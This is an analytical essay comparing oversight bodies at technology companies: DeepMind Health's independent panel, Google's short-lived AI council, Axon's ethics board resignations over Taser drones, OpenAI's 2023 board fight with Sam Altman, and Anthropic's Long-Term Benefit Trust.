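DeepMind founded its health division in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals. Its first product, an app called Streams, alerted doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose nine outsiders to review the division's work, including the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair.

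The panel's rules were almost the opposite of the ethics board's. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first report that members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. They could investigate anything and see whatever they wanted except confidential patient data. They had £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval, and spent £59,315 in the first year. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing.

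The most sensitive subject was patient data. In late 2015, before the panel existed, the Royal Free hospital trust in London sent DeepMind identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. The panel hired a law firm to examine DeepMind's role. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that it had broken its contract or breached confidence.

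DeepMind had paid for the panel that cleared it, which might look suspicious. But the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, finished its own investigation the day before the panel's report came out in July 2017, and ruled that the hospital had broken the law. The panel noted that the regulator, like the panel's own lawyers, considered DeepMind only the processor.

The panel also paid a security company to test the app and inspect the data centre. The testers found ten weaknesses of low severity and one of medium severity, and the panel published their reports. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. Microsoft replied that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

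In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the security problems, but DeepMind's response, printed on the same page, listed several fixes as still planned. Readers could spot the mismatch because the panel had published both.

Refusing confidentiality also had drawbacks. Huppert writes that the panel had a right to know what was happening inside DeepMind Health, but not at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, because some of that information required a non-disclosure agreement. Huppert also found that journalists sometimes exaggerated the panel's criticisms because they were used to companies sanitising "independent" reports and assumed that any published criticism hinted at something worse.

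The biggest risk turned out to be Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. In June 2018 the panel asked whether DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and whether a new chief executive could drop its commitments. It recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public promises reliable even where they weren't legally binding.

Five months later, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health. Hodson reports that partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contracts had moved to Google yet, and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

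The panel ended along with the division, and neither of the groups that took over its work set up anything similar. The panel had publicly identified the danger but had no power to act on it. Huppert doesn't say whether anyone had warned the members about the takeover.

By then the panel had accepted some limits too. Members agreed in 2018 to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that the company could respond. DeepMind's head of applied AI also got the final say on new members. The notice period seems reasonable, since it lets the company correct factual errors but not block criticism. The power over appointments is more worrying, because a company that picks its own reviewers can keep critics off the panel without censoring a report.

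### Google's 2019 council

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said the council would have no set agenda and no veto, but that its reports "will help keep us honest". Google planned to publish one report summarising the discussions, and encouraged members to share general lessons from them. It did not promise to publish or answer particular recommendations.

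Bryson (2019), a computer scientist on Google's ATEAC council, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that members were going to spend a whole day at their first meeting testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. Google told Bryson that it had chosen people who would say exactly what they thought but would also listen.

Two appointments drew objections on the first day. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her record on gay and transgender rights and to the foundation's claims about climate change. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, so her appointment was bound to reopen the argument over Project Maven, in which Google supplied AI to analyse US military drone footage. Google's staff had recently protested against the project, which led Google to write the AI principles that the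 council was supposed to help it apply.

Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew four days after the announcement. He said only that this wasn't "the right forum for me to engage in this important work" (Android Authority, *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess*). Gizmodo reported that Google employees began circulating a letter against James on Monday 1 April. The signers included nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates (Common Dreams, 2019). On Thursday 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

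### Why did Google's council collapse?

Publicity made the revolt possible, but it can't be enough on its own to destroy a council. Staff can't petition against someone they don't know has been appointed, and nobody petitioned against a member of DeepMind's secret board. Yet the health panel's members were public too, and it worked for more than two years on a subject that was already getting bad press.

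The council's lack of power isn't enough to explain its quick end either, since the health panel and Axon's board could also only advise, and both lasted for years. That weakness may still have mattered indirectly. A veto might have given Acquisti more reason to stay, but it might also have given critics even more reason to object to James and Gibbens.

Google also released the names before the council had done any work that members could defend. This probably hurt, because critics could judge the council only by who was on it. DeepMind announced its health panel early too, at the same time as the division it would review and about a year and a half before the panel's first report. But that panel could point from the start to terms that gave it its own budget and freedom to investigate, with no secrecy agreement.

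The choice of members is the explanation that best fits the events. The staff letter named James, and the first-day objections concerned James and Gibbens, while the health panel drew much milder criticism of its membership. One complaint, reported in Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, was that the panel lacked a data protection specialist. A company can fix that by adding one, but it's much harder to satisfy staff who consider a member's views disqualifying when the company chose that member partly for diversity.

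This still doesn't explain why Google cancelled the whole council instead of replacing one or two people. The council's lack of work is probably part of the reason. Google had no half-finished review to lose and no members who had built up a reputation for independence, so it gave up little by cancelling. This is a guess about Google's reasoning, since the company said only that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

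Secrecy would have prevented the petition but also hidden the reasons for it. Google could have first asked staff and the other members privately about the list of names. Bryson recalls that the email that "finally revealed" the other members' names arrived late and seemed important but easy to put off reading.

Vox suggested a different remedy, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). A better board would meet more often and make specific recommendations in public, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Meta's Oversight Board later worked in roughly this way. This approach might not have kept James on Google's board, but it would have let critics judge the board's recommendations as well as its membership.

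### Axon's private vote and public resignations

Axon's AI Ethics Board advised the company in private and in public, and in 2019 it published reports on face recognition and automated licence plate readers. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine departing members credited the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon also rejected their advice at times, a possibility they had accepted when they joined.

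In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered the company's proposal for a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against even this limited trial, but also set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway. Members had just started writing a public report on the proposal and their deliberations.

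On 2 June, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, linked to surveillance cameras and AI. The board had warned against real-time, persistent surveillance for years. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any use in schools (*Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*).

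Friedman had tried privately to stop the announcement. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman recalled begging Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, "not to go public" without consulting the board, which Friedman said its operating principles required. Smith argued in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety. That is a reason to discuss the drone openly, but Axon could have consulted its board first.

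Nine members of Axon's ethics board published their resignations on 6 June. News reports differ on the board's size. The Markup gives 12 members, while *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) gives 13. The members' statement doesn't give a total, but it reports an 8–4 vote, so 12 people voted. A thirteenth member who didn't vote would explain the difference.

The drone itself wasn't the only issue. Nine people resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had either supported it or not voted. Someone could support a narrow police trial and still refuse to serve a company that announced a far broader plan without consulting its own board.

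Axon paused the project, but not solely because of the resignations. The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers* dates the pause to three days after the announcement, which would be the day before the members published their statement. Smith may have known the statement was coming. EFF, a digital rights group, had also urged people to challenge Smith in an online question session, and many did. The pause didn't end Axon's wider plans for drones, and by September 2023 it had bought a company that makes them for the military.

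### What a public resignation achieves

Private advice can improve a product before the public sees it, and the company can accept it without embarrassment, but it only works if the company listens. A public resignation reaches customers, staff, journalists and lawmakers, who can put pressure on the company. It also tells them things they couldn't have learned otherwise. The resignations at Axon revealed that the board had voted 8–4 against a much milder version of the drone, and that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult the board.

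Resigning is also more convincing than complaining, because people who give up something valuable are less likely to be exaggerating a minor disagreement. The nine members who resigned at Axon gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning.

A quiet resignation has much less effect. Mike Bracken left the DeepMind Health panel in December 2017 because he worried that it was more window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and Huppert answered that freedom to speak made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected. The panel's next report listed Bracken with two other departing members when it named their replacements. Hodson's account of the dispute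 came out in 2019, after the panel had ended and could no longer change anything in response.

Employees who object to a company's decision have more influence when there are many of them, and also when they are hard to replace. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its military work, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he doubted Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but thought ten or fewer hard-to-replace people might make a difference. He appealed privately to senior people, but Google signed the deal he opposed.

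Turner was an employee, and companies need outside advisers for different reasons. A company can easily find someone else to attend four meetings a year, but the credibility that well-known critics lend it is harder to replace, especially if nine of them leave together and explain why.

Confidentiality can weaken the explanation for a resignation, because a member who can say only that they have "lost faith" leaves the public guessing why. Turner didn't quote private conversations without permission, so he told readers to discount his descriptions of them. Members of Axon's ethics board could give a vote count and describe a broken commitment, which the company could have disputed if they were wrong. An oversight body that wants resignation to remain a serious threat should therefore decide in advance which facts departing members may disclose.

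A threat to resign can work repeatedly, but once members resign, they no longer see or vote on new proposals, and the company can appoint more agreeable people. The members who stay are likely to be those who objected least. At Axon, the resignations removed at least four of the eight people who had voted against the trial, and at least five if the board had only 12 members, so the remaining board was less likely to oppose the next drone proposal.

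Members therefore have a reason to tolerate a lot before resigning, and a company that knows this can reject their advice repeatedly without much risk. Freedom to publish partly avoids this problem because members can publish criticism and keep their seats. The DeepMind Health panel criticised the company in 2017, checked its response, and criticised it again in 2018.

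## Did silence cost OpenAI's board its fight with Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's board probably lost its best chance of keeping Sam Altman out by staying silent, but a full explanation might not have been enough. The four directors who fired him as chief executive on 17 November 2023 gave one vague reason and added very little to it in the four days before his return, while staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed him.

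Before they fired Altman, the directors hid their plan so that nobody could stop it. Afterwards they withheld the details of their reasons, even from people whose support they needed. They had fairly good grounds for hiding the plan, but most of these no longer applied once he was out.

OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a business that sold AI products. Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. Sutskever sided with the outside members, giving them a four-to-two majority.

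### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave a long public account on a podcast in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter.

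She repeated this under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman came to trial. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she hadn't been surprised to find out from screenshots, because she was "used to the board not being very informed".

More examples came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a long investigation of the firing in March 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, lists the main ones:

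- Altman told directors that a safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model. Toner found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman owned OpenAI's investment fund and had not told the directors. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.
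- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing.

The last example followed an article Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. Sutskever disliked the article too, and he supported removing her a few weeks before the two of them voted with two other directors to fire Altman. So the four hadn't been a settled faction.

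Altman disputes the accusation of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He attributed the episode to misunderstandings.

Perhaps none of these incidents alone would get a chief executive fired, and the directors didn't claim otherwise. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior". A pattern was harder to explain in public than one large lie because showing it takes many small examples, and Toner said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each.

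### Why the directors prepared in secret

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He later testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. He then took his concerns to Toner, and the three independent directors asked him for screenshots to support them.

Ilya Sutskever produced a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, though only a partial record, is the best source on how the directors prepared.

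Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

That fear had some basis. By Hagey's account, when the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, complained to Altman about his management, he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Altman also needed to win over only one of the four directors to tie the vote at three to three, and even a few days' warning might have been enough.

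This secrecy left the directors with a poorly checked case. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed, for instance, that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job running the start-up funder Y Combinator. Murati had reportedly heard this from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't speak to several other people named in the memo either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

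Later testimony supported some of the secondhand evidence in Sutskever's memo. The memo said Altman had misled Murati by telling her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to go through safety review. Murati testified about a statement of this kind in 2026, and according to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked if Altman had been telling the truth. But Sutskever admitted that he didn't know if the model had gone through the review. He said the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

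Secrecy doesn't fully excuse the lack of checking, since Sutskever attributed it to an oversight rather than a fear of leaks. The memo included suggestions of people the directors might talk to, and he did not know whether anyone had done so. Outside lawyers could perhaps have interviewed a few of them in confidence. Each interview would have increased the risk of a leak, but the directors would have had a stronger case to present afterwards.

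### Five days of saying very little

According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. They made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know in advance that the board would fire Altman, though his company had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he thought a director should have contacted him first. Brockman, whom the other directors had removed from the board, quit OpenAI in protest.

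Altman's side had its own explanation almost at once. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Employees were therefore choosing between a simple story from people they knew and a single phrase from directors many had probably never met.

Nadella asked the directors to explain the word "candid". In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, he said that the wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company as closely tied to OpenAI as Microsoft, and that the directors could have described the incidents. He came away suspecting jealousy or poor communication.

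OpenAI's executives did not side with the board either. They told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That view is defensible, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But for employees deciding whom to support, it was alarming to hear from a director who wouldn't give details of what Altman had done.

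Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea but remembered the other directors as much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board issued another statement, which stood by its decision and said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It again gave no examples. The board also replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

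By then employees could leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyers had begun drawing up papers for a new company on Saturday, the day after the firing, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", to the replacement of Murati, and to the board's failure to provide written evidence for its allegations. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, signed too.

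The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. One of his conditions was that the old board leave, according to The Mendocino Voice. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

### Why the directors didn't explain themselves

The need for surprise can't justify the board's silence after Friday, because Altman already knew he had been fired. The most specific reason on record is that the directors were protecting Murati. Much of their evidence had come from her, and by Hagey's account they felt unable to say so. As interim chief executive, she would have had trouble leading employees who saw her as the informant against Altman.

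Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, replies that this can't explain why the board failed to tell Murati herself why it had fired him. The directors seem to have told her eventually. Early on Monday, more than two days after they had put her in charge, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you".

Altman also already knew that Murati had complaints about him. She had written a list of them in September 2022 and apparently gave it to him. The directors could still have wanted to hide that she had also complained to them, which is more serious inside a company than complaining to him. Even so, they had evidence that didn't depend on her. They knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. Toner had checked the safety approvals herself, and McCauley knew whether she had called for Toner's removal. The board could have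 described these incidents on Friday without exposing any employee.

Fear of a defamation suit may also have kept the directors quiet, especially as Altman had wealthy allies. In court, Sutskever criticised his fellow directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That remark doesn't establish that lawyers told them to stay silent. If the lawyers did, they were guarding against a suit that might never come while the board was losing control of the company. The directors could also have briefed Nadella and a few senior executives privately, at much less legal risk than making a public statement.

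Negotiations might have given the directors another reason to stay silent. In a text to Murati, Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If they were considering a deal, publishing a list of his faults could have ended the talks. But the board was losing support by the hour, so silence didn't help it in the negotiations.

A simpler explanation is that the directors didn't expect a revolt, so they had no plan for one and hadn't prepared an explanation of their decision. Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff. He also thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. This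 lack of preparation probably explains more of the silence than any principle of confidentiality does.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about a page.

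WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal".

The firm also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

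Both sides could find support in these findings. "Did not mandate removal" means that the board didn't have to fire Altman. It could still have been right to, because directors can dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust without proving misconduct. No general rule obliges a board to fire a chief executive who lies to it, so the phrase doesn't show that WilmerHale found no lies to the board, as some readers thought it did. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied.

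WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public post of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That finding clears the directors of inventing a pretext, but it doesn't settle whether they were right about Altman. It makes the vagueness of their statement look more damaging, since few people believed them even though they had given their real reasons.

The summary had the same weakness as the statement it reviewed. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) points out that it never explained what caused the loss of trust. Readers already knew that a relationship had broken down, but the summary didn't tell them whether Altman had hidden his ownership of the fund or misquoted one director to another. They also couldn't check WilmerHale's conclusions against any of its evidence.

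Outsiders also had reason to ask who had commissioned the review. Altman testified that he would return only to a board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Nadella acknowledged that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, at least two of whom the Microsoft group vetoed, though he described this as giving suggestions. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors on the special committee, joined OpenAI's board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but a finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis they were appointed to end.

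D'Angelo's position is harder to dismiss because he had voted to fire Altman, had read Sutskever's memo, and was still a director when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The review may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that a second fight would hurt the company more than Altman's faults would. Readers can't tell which from the summary, because it gave the board's verdict without its reasoning.

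A commenter in the online discussion *An OA update* reported being told that WilmerHale's investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality. This is hearsay, but if true, it would weaken the review further. Employees describing the behaviour of a chief executive who was back in charge would have had good reason to be careful, and a promise of confidentiality would have helped the investigators learn more. The investigators could have kept witnesses' names secret and still published the incidents they confirmed.

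### What came out later

Outsiders waited years for the kind of detail Nadella asked for over one weekend. Leaks revealed parts of the story within weeks, but named accounts came slowly.

| When | What became public | Time since the firing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The statement that Altman was not "consistently candid" | Same day |
| March 2024 | A summary of WilmerHale's findings, without incidents | Almost 4 months |
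| May 2024 | Toner's podcast interview, with the ChatGPT example | 6 months |
| March 2025 | Hagey's article, with specific incidents and Murati's role | 16 months |
| Late 2025 | Sutskever's deposition about the memo | About 2 years |
| May 2026 | Testimony at the Musk trial | 2½ years |

The trial mattered because witnesses spoke under oath and opposing lawyers could question their accounts. Four people who had worked closely with Altman described him in broadly similar ways. McCauley told the jury that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said she was concerned about Altman saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner and Sutskever described a pattern of dishonesty.

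These four accounts aren't independent. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, and Toner testified that his and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Toner and McCauley had also lost their seats in the fight, and Sutskever had since founded a competing company. The agreement among the accounts makes it more likely that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman, and fairly likely that they had grounds to, but it doesn't prove that each incident happened.

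Some of the testimony also seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing. Two of Hagey's examples involve safety approvals, and so does Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo. The accounts can be reconciled if the directors were troubled that Altman had misled people about the reviews, and not that the models themselves were dangerous. But a reader who had only the summary would have concluded that safety had nothing to do with the firing. False reports about safety reviews would be a serious matter for a board whose job included overseeing safety, even if every model turned out to be harmless.

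Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose for private gain. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle who was right about the firing, because the court didn't have to decide whether the 2023 board had treated Altman fairly. But outsiders did gain the evidence that came out during the case.

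### Would a full explanation have held the staff?

Several facts suggest that disclosing its evidence would have helped the board. Employees complained in their letter about the lack of evidence, and Nadella did so in court. Altman also had less support among senior people than it seemed that weekend. His chief scientist had written 52 pages against him, using material from his chief technology officer.

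The board needed Murati's support most. Toner testified that Murati didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to fire Altman. As Toner saw it, Murati could have done that herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped bring about the firing. Toner said Murati instead waited to see which side would prevail, not realizing that her own choice would influence the outcome.

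Murati's behaviour is also some of the best evidence that an explanation might have failed. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, and the directors had gone through their reasons with her by early Monday, but she still put her name first on the letter. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she signed because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

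Sutskever knew even more about the board's reasons, and he reversed himself too. According to CTech, he testified that he had expected the company to collapse otherwise. So two people who knew the case against Altman well, and still stood by their complaints years later, decided that week that other considerations mattered more.

The number of other people who seemed ready to leave had changed, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose an employee values a job at a healthy OpenAI at 10, at a collapsed OpenAI at 0, and at Microsoft at 6. If *q* is the chance that OpenAI collapses, staying is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), so the employee should stay only if *q* is below 0.4.

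Suppose a convincing explanation makes OpenAI under a new chief executive look better, raising the 10 to 12. The employee will then stay as long as *q* is below 0.5, which is only a small change. If hundreds of colleagues have already signed the letter and *q* has reached 0.8, even a very good explanation comes too late. On Friday evening, when *q* was presumably much lower, the same explanation could have stopped some of the first people from signing, which would have kept *q* from rising for everyone else.

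The example makes the choice look harder than it was, because signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. Employees who wanted Altman back, or just wanted the crisis to end, could sign a threat to leave and hope they would never have to carry it out. Altman's supporters needed only that threat, but siding with the board meant accepting a real risk of losing the company they worked for.

A planned share sale increased that risk. Many employees held shares in OpenAI, and investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Even if the directors had explained what Altman had done, they couldn't have promised that the sale would go ahead without him.

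Later events at OpenAI show how strongly shares can influence people. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they broke an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who had also left, was willing to give up his shares to speak freely. Altman said he hadn't known about the terms and was embarrassed by them.

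If people would agree to stay silent to protect their shares, many would probably have signed a letter for the same reason, whatever the board told them about Altman. But money can't explain everyone's choice. Sutskever had one of the largest known stakes in the company, and he testified that he wasn't worried about losing it that weekend. He said he reversed himself to save OpenAI.

Microsoft might not have acted very differently with more information. Nadella wanted to reassure customers and to stop OpenAI's people from starting a new company or joining a competitor. Those reasons would have applied even if he had believed every word of Sutskever's memo. McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted to restore things to how they had been, though Nadella denied ever demanding that the board reinstate Altman. A private briefing could still have affected the terms of Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's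 researchers. If Nadella had distrusted Altman, he might have offered them jobs without making Altman their boss, which would have made the offer less useful for bringing Altman back to OpenAI.

Describing Altman's conduct would not have fixed the board's other mistakes either. Employees objected to the way it had fired him and to its replacement of Murati. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" as long as he had no control over advanced AI. She may have exaggerated, but if employees heard anything similar, a list of Altman's lies would have done little to reassure them about the directors.

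The directors' best opportunity was therefore probably before the announcement and in the first few hours after it. They could have secured public support from Murati, who already knew much of the evidence, before naming her. They could also have called Nadella an hour before the news broke, which would have left Altman little time to respond, and included two or three incidents from their own experience in Friday's statement. They could have done all this without publishing the memo or their discussions.

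Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that a company's self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This view is convenient for them, because it makes their own silence matter less, but they have a point about the limits of disclosure. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, and a better explanation might have persuaded more people that it was right to do so. But it would still have been asking hundreds of employees to risk a great deal of money on that judgement, while Microsoft offered them all another job.

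## What can outsiders verify about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Outsiders can now check most of the formal powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), because the company filed the trust agreement on 26 October 2026. But they can't check whether the trustees have ever used those powers, or the threat of them, to change a decision Anthropic's managers wanted to make.

OpenAI's board found out in 2023 that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive can fail when staff and investors resist it. The LTBT's power is less direct than that board's was, because its trustees choose most of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

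### How the trustees' power reaches the company

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board. Only Shah was still a trustee in October 2026.

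Because trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the others every year. The trustees must consult the company about appointments but, as Morley and colleagues describe the rule, don't need its consent.

Companies often pay their directors partly in shares, but the trustees own none, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke joined in July. A rising share price therefore doesn't make them richer. They can still have other reasons to please the company, such as the prospect of a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar took an executive job at Anthropic after only about seven months as a trustee.

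The trustees' power over the board comes from a special stock called Class T. The trust owned 1,000 shares of it until a technical change in September 2026 merged them into one. The number of directors the stock elects grew to four of seven as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise the executives to wait, ask the directors to step in, or replace directors who refused, but they couldn't forbid the release themselves. Anthropic states in its share-sale filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and that Class T stock carries no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. So the Wall Street Journal's report that the trust could block important decisions was probably true only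 in the sense that the trust can choose directors who would block them.

Finding and electing new directors could take weeks or months, but a company can release a model in a day. The trustees' influence over urgent decisions therefore depends on whether the current directors already share their concerns and whether the trustees hear about those decisions early.

### What the company has to tell the trustees

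Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain major steps. loops gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out what each class of stock can do: the handover of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Neither example covers the ordinary release of a new model.

The trustees have to ask for any other information, and the company may refuse on grounds such as customer confidentiality. Morley and colleagues give only examples of these grounds, so there may be more. They don't mention anyone who would settle a dispute over whether a refusal was justified. The trustees could replace directors who supported an unreasonable refusal, but might need the withheld information to know it was unreasonable.

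A right to ask for information also helps only people who know what to ask about. OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know to ask about ChatGPT before its launch. Anthropic's trustees are further from daily business than directors are, so they probably depend even more on executives to volunteer information.

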